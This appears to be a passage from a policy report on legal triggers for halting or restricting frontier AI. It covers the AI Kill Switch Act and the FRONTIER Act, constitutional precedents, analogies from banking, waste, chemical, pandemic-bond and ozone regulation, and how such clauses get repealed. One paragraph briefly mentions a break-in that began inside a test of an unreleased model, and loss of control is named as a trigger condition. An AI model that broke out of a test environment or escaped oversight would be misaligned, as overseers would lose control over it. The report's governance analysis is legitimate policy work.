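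The trigger in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is an incident that has already happened, so the department would not have to predict a future catastrophe. As TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* explains, covered incidents include a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The damage figure is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. The responses are also graduated. The act lists measures such as suspending a system, shutting it down, or moving an operation that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. It also accounts for the risk that such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. For example, a sudden shutdown could kill patients if a hospital network ran on the model.

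But the bill's definitions would probably not cover the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that covered incidents must occur outside structured testing and that covered systems are those offered to third parties. The break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Developers would also have 15 days to report an incident, a long delay before anyone can order a shutdown.

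The two bills could conflict if Congress passed both. The FRONTIER Act lets another law authorize a restriction on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only if that law expressly refers to the act's emergency section. Homeland Security could argue that its order rested on a past incident rather than an imminent risk, but a developer would reply that the purpose of a shutdown is to prevent the next incident. An express reference to the emergency section in the other bill would settle the dispute.

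### From an audit to a halt

A trigger can impose duties that range widely in severity, and each duty needs its own way to end. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill in 2024 that would have required federal permits for the most capable systems. In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed an international version, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine developers' models, information security and governance, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

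| Duty | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, every year for large developers | The developer drops below the size tier |
| Adequacy assessment | FRONTIER Act, at least every six months for very large developers | The developer drops below the top tier |
| Minimum safeguards | ARI's federal standards | A revision that keeps the same margin of safety, or the end of the whole law |
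| Corrective order | Trahan's revision of November 2026 | Open until the bill text appears |
| Licence | Center for AI Policy's model bill | A permit allows the activity, but the need for permits remains |
| Halt | FRONTIER Act emergency order | Rescission, expiry or a court ruling |
| International pause | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | By implication, a finding that the risks have become acceptable |

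The audit and the assessment end for reasons unrelated to safety. A developer can leave the tier if its spending falls, even if its safety record is terrible, but an excellent record doesn't release it. That is acceptable for cheap duties that mostly produce information. For a costly duty, the exit condition should match the trigger, so that a developer that triggered the duty by failing a test can end it by passing an equivalent one.

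The FRONTIER Act is weakest in the middle of this range. Suppose an IVO reports on 1 June that too many employees can copy a developer's model weights, and recommends that two people approve every transfer. The developer has until 15 June to describe what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate, and by 1 July the developer must send the Under Secretary a report that includes the opinion. The developer could be fined for filing late or for a material misstatement, but the bill's list of violations does not include failing to make the fix.

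The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check on progress, but would again find that the developer had not acted. The bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but this phrase appears among the rules for IVOs, so a developer could argue that it applies only to IVOs.

The bill also contains a trigger for new danger. If new information or a new capability means that an earlier favourable assessment no longer holds, the IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days, without waiting for an official to ask. The report starts the same exchange of letters on a shorter timetable, and the developer still has no clear duty to fix anything. The bill goes beyond further reporting only if the IVO also finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

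A corrective order, the most important addition planned in Trahan's November revision, would close this gap. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the bill text had not yet followed, so nobody outside has seen the wording. The order's effect will depend mainly on whether the Under Secretary "may" or "must" issue one when an IVO finds a developer's response inadequate. A self-executing version could require the developer to carry out the IVO's recommendation within 30 days unless the Under Secretary published a reason for changing it. The order would end when a different IVO confirmed that the fix worked, so that the first IVO could not prolong its own employment.

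The emergency power lets the Secretary make an order conditional on specified safeguards. For example, the Secretary could forbid a release until the developer had secured the model's weights, instead of forbidding it outright. But the Secretary can issue such an order only when the risk is already imminent. Allowing the same kind of conditional order at a lower level of danger would satisfy Fathom's request for tools that work earlier.

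A licensing system requires the developer to apply before it starts, whereas a halt power lets it continue until the government acts. An overworked licensing agency therefore causes delay instead of an unexamined release. Licensing suits the most dangerous models, if officials can tell which ones those are, but it would heavily burden routine updates and gives officials great power over individual companies. Khan notes that Anthropic's June 2026 framework took a similar approach to OpenAI's question, with aviation-style testing and a government power to block or reverse deployments that fail.

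The treaty has to settle what happens when a country's institute does not confirm that a trigger is met. If a pause needed the American institute's consent, the trigger would be optional for the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. If a majority of institutes could overrule the American one, the United States would have less reason to join. Joint audits might make agreement easier, because the institutes would be looking at the same evidence, but a government could still tell its institute how to vote.

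### What American law allows

A clause that relies on a verifier could read, "If an IVO reports that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the developer must stop adding new users on the seventh day, unless the Secretary has published reasons for rejecting the report." This duty takes effect automatically unless the Secretary publishes reasons in time, and it restricts the developer less than a full halt would. Several lines of Supreme Court cases bear on whether the clause would survive a legal challenge.

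Congress may pass a law whose effect depends on a later finding. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that required the president to suspend duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and other goods from countries whose duties he found unequal and unreasonable. Congress had chosen the consequence, and the president only had to find that the condition existed. The sample clause has the same structure, and its condition requires judgement, as did deciding whether a foreign tariff was unreasonable.

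*J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928) held that Congress must give whoever uses a delegated power an "intelligible principle" to follow. The law in that case let the president adjust tariffs to equalize production costs at home and abroad. A trigger that uses the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes figures for casualties and damage, should pass this test easily. The bill's benchmark for IVO assessments, whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, is looser. It would probably pass too, because courts have accepted standards as vague as the "public interest", but two honest IVOs could apply it to the same model and reach opposite results.

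The Constitution also limits who can decide that a trigger is met. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court held that the Comptroller General could not determine binding spending cuts under a deficit-control law, because Congress could remove him from office. The FRONTIER Act has the Comptroller General report on the market for IVOs, which is allowed, but Congress could not give that official, or one of its own committees, the power to declare a model too dangerous. *Bowsher* does not bar the sample clause, because Congress does not control IVOs.

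The harder objection is that an IVO is a private company. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Three years later, in *Currin v. Wallace*, it upheld tobacco inspections that could begin in a market only if two-thirds of voting growers approved. Congress can therefore write a rule that takes effect only if a private party decides a condition is met. The sample clause is closer to the tobacco law as long as Congress, not the IVO, specifies the restriction. The clause would be closer to the coal law if the IVO also worked for a rival developer.

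*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) is the most useful recent precedent. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidize service for poor and rural users, and a private non-profit company projects how much the programme will need. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement 6–3 because the company advised the commission and remained subordinate to it. The FCC's rules also treat the projections as approved if the commission takes no action within 14 days, which is close to how the sample clause treats silence.

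The comparison is imperfect because the company's projections feed into a formula, whereas an IVO would judge whether a product might kill people, and the restriction could cost one developer hundreds of millions of dollars. A court might want proof that the Secretary had really reviewed the report. Congress could strengthen the clause by giving the Secretary full access to the IVO's evidence and the power to overrule the IVO at any time. Requiring the Secretary to sign every report would be safer still, but it would make the trigger discretionary. ARI's government examiners would avoid the problem of private power, though their superiors could tell them not to make a finding.

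*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) affects how a trigger should be worded. Before that decision, courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. They now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they still give agencies considerable room on questions of fact and on choices Congress has expressly left to them. If the Secretary decided that an "impending" risk included one that might materialize in eight months, a judge could disagree. An IVO's reading of the word would carry no special authority.

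A trigger based on a number or a specified test result leaves less for a judge to interpret. Congress can also expressly let the Secretary define terms such as "loss of control" by regulation, within limits set in the statute. That authority would make the determination less likely to be overturned in court, but a later Secretary could use it to narrow the definition, after notice and comment, until almost nothing met it.

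Courts can do less about an official who never decides. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Court held that judges can compel an agency to take a specific action only if the law requires that action, so a judge could not make the Secretary issue an order under a clause that says "may". If the statute said that the Secretary "shall accept or reject each referral within seven days", a judge could enforce the deadline but could not dictate the answer. Even then, a plaintiff would need standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court could remedy, and a general fear of catastrophe is unlikely to be enough. The sample clause avoids most of this difficulty because the restriction begins without a lawsuit, and the developer, which plainly has standing, has to sue.

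## How automatic triggers have worked in other fields

The Constitution allows Congress to write a trigger that takes effect without an official's decision, but a lawful trigger can still fire too late or never. Other fields have dealt with this problem for decades. Three American laws, a World Bank insurance scheme and the treaty on the ozone layer each set in advance the conditions for stricter action or emergency payments.

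### Capital ratios for American banks

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, supervisors often let troubled institutions carry on in the hope that they would grow out of their problems. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which imposes stricter duties on a bank as its capital falls. Capital is roughly the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts, so it absorbs losses before depositors or the federal deposit insurance fund have to. These thresholds applied during the 2008 crisis:

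| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 (core) capital | Leverage ratio | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | No dividends, limits on growth, a plan to restore capital |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Limits on executives' pay, changes of management, orders to raise capital |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | | | Closure, generally within 90 days |

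The first two ratios give more weight to risky assets, while the leverage ratio treats all assets alike. A bank drops a category if it misses any one of them. A bank with 9% total capital, 6% Tier 1 capital and a 3.5% leverage ratio would pass the first two tests but still be undercapitalized.

The figures come from the bank's own quarterly reports. According to *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the Offices of Inspector General of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, the mandatory restrictions then apply "by operation of law", without any action by a regulator. Closing a bank does require a decision, but the regulator can extend the 90-day period only if the FDIC agrees and they document their reasons.

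The financial crisis was the trigger's first serious test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted 569 banks that fell into these three categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of those, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. Another 25 banks failed without first meeting the trigger. The trigger therefore preceded 92% of the failures, but it came too late to save the fund much money. The median loss was 27.7% of assets at failed banks that had met the trigger and 29.1% at those that had not. After controlling for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by one to three percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

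Bank capital gave little warning of failure because it falls only when a bank recognizes its losses. The inspectors general found that failed banks had been undercapitalized for a median of two quarters. Of 108 failed banks they reviewed, 20 had dropped straight from adequately capitalized or better to critically undercapitalized. Banks also tended to overvalue their loans. Of the FDIC-supervised banks that met the trigger, 22% amended their reports, often after an examination had found problems.

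Other indicators moved earlier than capital. GAO found that a one-standard-deviation rise in bad loans increased a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8% to 7.8%. In a model that combined several indicators, banks that later failed without meeting the capital trigger had an average failure risk of about 20%, compared with 3% for healthy banks. But if a trigger applied to 100 banks that each had a 20% risk, about 80 would survive the year anyway. An earlier trigger would therefore need to require something milder than closure.

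Supervisors had often identified problems before the banks failed. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, on average for more than a year. Regulators could also move a bank into a lower category for unsafe practices, regardless of its capital. The inspectors general found that only one agency used this power between 2006 and early 2010, and it did so twice. By contrast, regulators closed 105 of 117 critically undercapitalized banks within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days.

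This is good evidence that officials follow a binding rule more reliably than they use an optional power. The comparison is imperfect because the closed banks were already close to collapse and regulators had other tools for the rest. Most of the sampled banks that met the trigger were already under formal enforcement orders, but the inspectors general found that regulators had usually issued those orders only after the banks' finances had begun to decline.

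The same weakness reappeared in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed at an estimated cost to the fund of $22.5 billion. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) shows that both had looked strong on capital. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's parent had a core capital ratio of 12%, above the average for banks of its size, and Signature's was 10%. Examiners had been warning Signature since 2018 about its ability to meet sudden withdrawals, but the FDIC took no enforcement action until the day before the bank failed.

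In a 1991 report, also called *Bank Supervision*, GAO proposed a "tripwire system" based on specific unsafe practices. It now wants Congress to add triggers based on interest-rate risk, concentrated lending or poor management. FDIC officials saw advantages in this but warned that the factors behind past crises might not matter in the next one. GAO recorded that Congress had taken no action by February 2026 and that Federal Reserve staff were still reviewing their escalation procedures that August.

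For AI, the closest equivalent to bank capital is reported damage, which is fairly objective but comes late. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. This makes the banks safer, but the benefit is hard to count and the bank figures leave it out. An AI developer that stays just below a compute threshold gains no comparable safety. The choice of indicator therefore affects what firms do before the trigger as well as after it.

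Hundreds of banks failed, so GAO could check which indicators had predicted failure. Nobody can calibrate an AI trigger in the same way, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and no catastrophe on record.

### Bans on burying hazardous waste

In 1976 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 18 months to write its main rules on hazardous waste. EPA issued the core rules in May 1980, about two years late, and its landfill standards only in 1982. When Congress amended the law in 1984, it added provisions that lawyers call hammers. *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, an article in the Environmental Law Reporter, explains that if EPA missed a deadline, strict rules already written into the statute would take effect.

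The trigger for the land-disposal bans was a date. Congress divided hazardous wastes into groups and set a deadline for each. If EPA had not issued treatment standards by then, companies could no longer bury that waste, or could do so only under tight conditions. If EPA did issue standards, companies could bury waste that met them. Congress had already decided that burying untreated waste was unacceptable, so nobody had to determine that a particular waste had become more dangerous.

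The bans would have fallen on industry, so companies that relied on landfills had a strong reason to want EPA to finish its work. EPA's record was much better this time:

| Group of wastes | Deadline | Date of EPA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | 7 November 1986 |
| "California list", including certain acids, metals and cyanides | 8 July 1987 | 8 July 1987 |
| First third of the remaining listed wastes | 8 August 1988 | 17 August 1988 |
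| Second third | 8 June 1989 | 23 June 1989 |
| Last third | 8 May 1990 | 1 June 1990 |

The first three rule dates come from the federal list in J. J. Keller's *Purpose and scope*. By publication date, EPA met two of the five deadlines and missed the other three by 9 to 24 days, compared with earlier delays of more than two years. It backdated the late rules to take effect on their deadlines. EPA also issued separate standards for businesses that produce small amounts of waste a week before the deadline of 31 March 1986.

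The dates make EPA's record look slightly better than it was, because the 1988 rule left many wastes in its group without a standard. Congress had prepared for this with a "soft hammer". Until May 1990, a company could put such waste in a landfill only if the site met minimum technical requirements and the company certified that no practical treatment was available. After that, the full ban would apply. The fallback therefore applied whether EPA set only some of the standards or none at all. EPA could also postpone a ban for up to two years if the country had too little treatment capacity.

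An AI law could use the same device to protect model weights. Congress could write basic security requirements into the statute that would take effect on a set date unless the agency had issued its own by then.

But the hammers worked under favourable conditions. EPA could base its standards on treatment methods that engineers had already demonstrated, whereas nobody has a proven method for keeping a highly capable AI agent under control. Without one, an agency might meet the deadline with an empty standard. A hammer also takes effect only if the agency misses its deadline, so an administration that opposed the law could defeat it by issuing a weak rule on time.

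Writing such detailed fallbacks also takes an unusual legislature. The law journal article *The 1984 RCRA Amendments* says that many of the provisions read like agency regulations. In *Strengthening of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act in 1984*, Ottinger called passing such strong amendments a remarkable feat.

### Proof of risk before testing in the chemicals law

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, by contrast, EPA could require a company to test a chemical only after issuing a formal rule. To do so, EPA had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and it reached many people or much of the environment. EPA also had to show that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary.

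EPA therefore had to make the determination and bear the burden of proof, and the determination only required companies to produce information. But testing was often the best way to find evidence of risk, so if a company had never tested a chemical, EPA had little to support a finding that it might be dangerous. A company that tested voluntarily might also give EPA evidence to support further demands.

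Little testing followed. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) found that EPA had obtained complete test data for only six chemicals since the act passed, and had not finished assessing those six. In *Chemical Regulation*, Stephenson (2006) testified for GAO that EPA had required testing of fewer than 200 (about 0.3%) of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews in 1979. Many of the others may not have needed testing, but in 1990 EPA had no list of those that didn't.

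New chemicals also reached the market with little data. Companies introduced about 700 a year, and GAO reported in 2009 that companies generally did not voluntarily test them for toxicity. EPA instead used models to predict a new chemical's toxicity from that of chemicals with similar molecular structures.

EPA later tried harder and required tests for 34 chemicals between 2009 and 2013, according to GAO's 2013 report *Chemical Regulation*. That was about eight a year, compared with at most about seven a year between 1979 and 2006. The extra effort barely changed the pace, which suggests that the legal requirement was a large part of the problem.

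Congress reformed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. EPA can now order tests when it needs the data to assess a chemical, without first finding that the chemical may be risky. It must also make a formal determination before a company can manufacture a new chemical, and it has deadlines for reviewing existing ones. But GAO warned in 2023 that without better workforce planning, EPA would probably continue to struggle to hire and keep the staff it needed to meet the deadlines.

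To avoid repeating the original mistake, an AI law has to require dangerous-capability tests without making an agency first show that the model is probably dangerous.

The comparison exaggerates the difficulty in one respect, because EPA faced tens of thousands of chemicals. An AI regulator might face a few dozen frontier models a year and could realistically have all of them tested. Unlike most chemical companies, leading AI developers also run and publish many tests voluntarily, although they might run or publish fewer if a bad result had legal consequences.

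### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

After the Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016 killed at least 11,300 people in West Africa, the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to get money to poor countries faster. In July 2017 it sold bonds whose investors would lose some or all of their money if a severe outbreak met predefined conditions. Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank* reports that investors received interest 6.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate on the safer bonds and 11.1 points above it on the riskier ones. The facility also used swaps, contracts that worked similarly.

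The conditions combined deaths, geographic spread and growth in cases, and varied by disease. AIR Worldwide, a private risk-modelling company, determined whether an outbreak had met all of them. Neither the bank nor the investors had a say in the calculation. Once AIR reported that the conditions were met, the money went to the facility for distribution to eligible countries.

Ebola returned in August 2018, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The outbreak passed the lowest death threshold of 250 by the end of that year and eventually killed more than 2,200 people. But the terms also required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and Uganda recorded only a few, so the bonds never paid out for this outbreak. A separate cash window without these conditions provided some money.

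The trigger worked as designed. The World Bank (2020) describes the facility as designed for large outbreaks that cross borders, and this one stayed almost entirely within one country. However, every added condition is another way for a trigger to miss a real emergency. If an emergency has a 90% chance of meeting each of three independent conditions, it has only a 73% chance of meeting all three.

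COVID-19 did meet them, but slowly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 January 2020 | The World Health Organization declares an international emergency |
| 11 March | It describes the outbreak as a pandemic |
| 31 March | The last condition, on exponential growth, is met |
| 16 April | AIR determines that the facility must pay |
| 27 April | The World Bank announces $195.84 million for 64 countries |
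| 30 September | The last of the money has reached the countries |

An earlier AIR report had found that the bonds did not have to pay out yet, and Gulf Times reports that bondholders were divided over what AIR would conclude. According to Devex's *A 'hunger pandemic,' ODA levels in flux*, the facility's steering body learned of the final result on 17 April, 17 days after the outbreak met the last condition.

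When the trigger was met, the world's poorest countries had reported 4,653 cases. By 24 April they had reported 35,195, according to Artemis, a news site that covers catastrophe bonds. Reported cases were doubling about every eight days, so they would have roughly quadrupled during the wait for AIR's report. More testing may explain some of the rise. Poor countries with few tests would also have reported fewer cases early on, which could delay any trigger based on reported figures.

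The scheme is encouraging in one respect, because a private company with no stake in the outcome applied a published formula and investors lost their money as a result. Legislators writing AI laws could use a similar arrangement for any trigger that can be calculated. It would be much harder to use for a finding such as loss of control, which no formula can settle.

The bonds also show the danger of making a trigger precise enough to satisfy the people who stand to lose from it. Investors needed exact terms to price the risk, and those terms excluded an Ebola outbreak that killed thousands. AI developers have a similar reason to ask for numerical conditions. But a late halt is more serious than a late payment, because money can still help treat patients after an outbreak has spread, but a halt cannot recover model weights that someone has already copied.

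### Scheduled reviews under the ozone treaty

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits the production and consumption of chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators and aerosols. Its escalation begins with a scheduled review. Since 1990, the parties have had to assess the limits at least every four years, after expert panels report on the science, environmental effects, available technology and costs.

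Under the *Montreal Protocol*, the parties "may decide" on adjustments based on the experts' assessments, so the step from review to stricter limits is discretionary. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes separate majorities of developed and developing countries. Adjustments bind even the countries that vote against them. According to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, decisions normally take effect six months after formal notice, without each country having to ratify a new treaty.

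The parties used this procedure quickly. The limits on the main CFCs in developed countries tightened twice within five years:

| Year of decision | Limit on the main CFCs in developed countries |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Half the 1986 level from mid-1998 |
| 1990 | None from 2000, with limited exceptions |
| 1992 | None from 1996, with limited exceptions |

*Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, a list by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), also includes changes agreed in 1995 and 1997. The September 1997 changes took effect on 4 June 1998, less than nine months later, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1997 in Montreal at the Ninth Meeting* (1997). In 2022, the treaty's scientific panel expected ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by around 2040.

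Under the original treaty, the cut in CFCs to half the 1986 level would take effect by default unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Countries that wanted to keep producing CFCs therefore could not stop the cut just by preventing agreement. Later decisions replaced the cut with stricter limits before it was due.

A legislature could copy the treaty's compulsory expert review and its quick procedure for tightening existing limits. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, reviews of the coverage thresholds can only lead to increases. Parties to the treaty can use the quick procedure to tighten controls on chemicals already listed, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment that countries must ratify. An AI regulator with similar powers could tighten a cyber standard quickly but would have to go back to the legislature to address a danger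 that the statute did not mention.

The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly for reasons that had little to do with its procedure. A few large companies made most of the CFCs and developed substitutes they could sell instead. Scientists could measure the chemicals in the atmosphere without the producers' permission, whereas outsiders need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model properly. A review every four years was frequent enough because CFCs remain in the air for decades, but it would probably be too slow for AI, since companies release new models every few months.

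### How the five designs compare

| Case | Does the indicator lead or lag the harm? | Who bears the burden of proof? | What happens by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Lags | The bank, which must restore its capital | Restrictions begin, but a regulator must close the bank |
| Hazardous waste | Neither, since the trigger is a date | Whoever wants disposal to continue | The statutory restrictions begin |
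| Chemicals before 2016 | Tests could lead, but EPA seldom obtained them | EPA | The chemical stays on sale untested |
| Pandemic bonds | Lags, because people must already have died | Nobody argues a case, but reported figures must meet every condition | Investors keep their money |
| Ozone treaty | Partly leads, through scientific projections | Parties that want stricter limits | The agreed schedule of cuts continues |

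These cases were chosen because they are well documented, and three of them come from one country, so they are not a representative sample and cannot show how often automatic triggers succeed. Triggers that work without controversy may attract few auditors, and those that legislators reject leave no record.

Lagging indicators were popular partly because they were hard to dispute. The inspectors general quote a Senate report that called capital "a strong, objective measure of an institution in trouble". A death count is similarly objective. Leading indicators usually need more interpretation, which gives opponents more to argue about. The ozone assessments had less of this problem because atmospheric chemists could check their models against measurements. AI capability tests are not yet backed by models that can be checked in this way.

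The clearest evidence on the burden of proof comes from EPA, which worked under both kinds of law at once. Under one act, industry was free to continue if EPA did nothing, and by the spring of 1990 the agency had complete test data for six chemicals. Under the other, EPA's inaction would restrict industry, and by then the agency had met or narrowly missed every deadline for the land-disposal rules. The tasks were different, since EPA already knew that the wastes were hazardous, but it worked much faster under the second act with the same presidents in office.

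A strict default need not halt an activity. The soft hammer restricted landfills without closing them, and banks face limits on dividends long before closure.

None of the five designs combined a leading indicator, a burden of proof on industry and a strict default. An AI law could combine them by requiring a capability test before release, and by requiring safeguards after a warning result unless the developer showed that the result was wrong. The waste law suggests that such a default could be effective, but legislators would still need a test that gave early enough warning.

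## How escalation clauses are reversed, and what makes reversal harder

A strict default lasts only as long as later legislators leave it in place. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that one legislature cannot limit the powers of the next, so Congress cannot write an escalation clause that a later Congress is unable to repeal. But a repeal bill faces the same filibuster and veto as any other, and opponents often have a cheaper way to stop a clause from working:

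| Route | Who has to act | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | The legislature and usually the executive; for an executive order, the president alone | Nothing |
| Postponement | The legislature | The same duty with a later date |
| Raised threshold | The legislature, or an official if the statute allows it | The duty, for fewer firms |
| Finding withheld or withdrawn | One official | A duty that nothing brings into force |
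| Unfunded regulator | The legislature in a spending bill, or the regulator's own head | A duty that nobody enforces |
| Preemption | Congress | A state law that the state cannot apply |

A state's clause can be reversed by any of the six routes. If each had a 10% chance of succeeding over ten years, independently of the others, the clause would have a 53% chance of surviving. Blocking one route completely would raise that only to 59%, or less if opponents then put more effort into the other five.

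### Automatic cuts that Congress would not accept

In 1997 Congress adopted the sustainable growth rate, a formula for the fees paid to doctors by Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. If total spending on doctors' services grew faster than a target linked to economic growth, fees would fall automatically. A cut of 4.8% took effect in 2002. Congress blocked or reversed every later cut, passing 17 laws to do so between 2003 and 2014.

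Most of those laws postponed a cut without canceling the requirement to recover the overspending that triggered it, so the next cut was larger. Five postponed cuts of 5% would together reduce fees by about 23%. By spring 2015 the pending cut was about 21%, and Congress repealed the formula by 392 votes to 37 in the House and 92 to 8 in the Senate.

The trigger took effect automatically, as written, but it had two problems. The penalty fell on all doctors alike, so a surgeon who performed fewer operations lost as much as one who performed more. Also, only Congress could prevent a cut, whereas the EPA could prevent a ban on burying hazardous waste by issuing a standard. An AI law should avoid both problems, as well as penalties that accumulate each time someone postpones them.

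The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 used automatic spending cuts to enforce a falling limit on the federal deficit. Congress relaxed the limits two years later:

| Fiscal year | Limit set in 1985 ($ billion) | Limit set in 1987 ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
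| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The cuts depended on a forecast made near the start of the fiscal year, and there was no penalty if the actual deficit turned out larger, so an optimistic forecast could satisfy the law. By 1990 the gap was too wide for an optimistic forecast to hide, and closing it would have required severe cuts. Congress replaced the deficit limits with caps on annual spending and a rule that new tax and benefit laws had to pay for themselves. These rules applied to Congress's own decisions, whereas a recession or a rescue of failed banks could raise the deficit whatever Congress did. They lasted until 2002, although Congress found ways around them once the budget was in surplus.

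An AI trigger based on forecasts could be manipulated in the same way if the people who wanted to avoid the mandate also produced the forecasts. The 1990 replacement also suggests that a duty is easier to defend if the firm controls whether it complies. For example, a developer can secure its own model weights but cannot keep the whole industry's risk below a fixed level.

### A higher threshold for banks

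The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied stricter federal standards to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which standards to keep for banks above $100 billion. The Senate passed the change 67 to 31, exceeding the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster.

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and failed the following March. The Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023 by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, concluded that the 2018 law and the way the Federal Reserve applied it had reduced standards and encouraged less assertive supervision. The review estimated that under the earlier rules, the bank would have fallen about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023.

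Under the old threshold, a shortfall in December would have given supervisors a clear breach to act on three months before the run. The bank might still have failed, since depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a single day, and the review also found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses without forcing the bank to fix them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a similar change to a threshold would not need a vote in Congress.

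### A finding that officials can withhold or withdraw

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set vehicle standards for an air pollutant once the agency's administrator finds that it endangers public health or welfare. In 2007 the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases could qualify. That December, EPA staff drafted a finding and emailed it to the White House, where officials declined to open the message. The next administration issued the finding in December 2009.

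On 12 February 2026 EPA rescinded the finding and the vehicle greenhouse gas standards that depended on it. The agency relied mainly on a new reading of its legal powers and did not need to show that the science had changed. Health and environmental groups challenged the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington. Although the standards were based on a "shall" in the statute, their existence still depended on who was administrator.

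Withdrawing a published finding takes longer than declining to make one, because the agency has to go through public comment and give reasons that a court can review. If an official never makes the finding, there may be nothing to challenge in court, as would happen if the Secretary of Commerce ignored a referral under the FRONTIER Act. Requiring an early finding on each model therefore gives a statute some protection, even if a later administration could try to reverse the finding.

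### A law without an office

In the Noise Control Act of 1972, Congress told EPA to limit noise from products such as trucks and air compressors. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration ended funding for EPA's noise office, with Congress's agreement. Congress never repealed the act, and EPA's existing product standards still preempted different state standards, even though the agency had no office to update them. Without a working regulator, federal preemption can keep an old federal rule in place and block newer state ones.

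The federal testing unit for AI could become weaker in a similar way. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and the administration has renamed it twice, first as CAISI and then as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how changes in leadership and staff have affected the unit's capacity and independence. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the unit, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

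### What has already been reversed in AI policy

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and 448 days after Biden signed it. The order required little of private developers beyond reporting, so the case shows that a president can revoke even the light first stage of an escalating design with one signature. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations outlasted the order because California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all adopted it.

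Colorado took two years to reverse its AI Act of 2024, which dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, not with frontier models. Governor Jared Polis signed the act while asking legislators to change it. They first moved its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Then, about six weeks before that date, they replaced it with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) reports that the legislature removed the original act's duty of care, risk management program and impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when they use an automated system and explain its role if the decision goes against them. Colorado therefore moved from mandates to disclosure, the opposite of an escalating design. Elon Musk's xAI and the Department of Justice had sued over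 the original act, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the legislature rewrote it before any court ruled.

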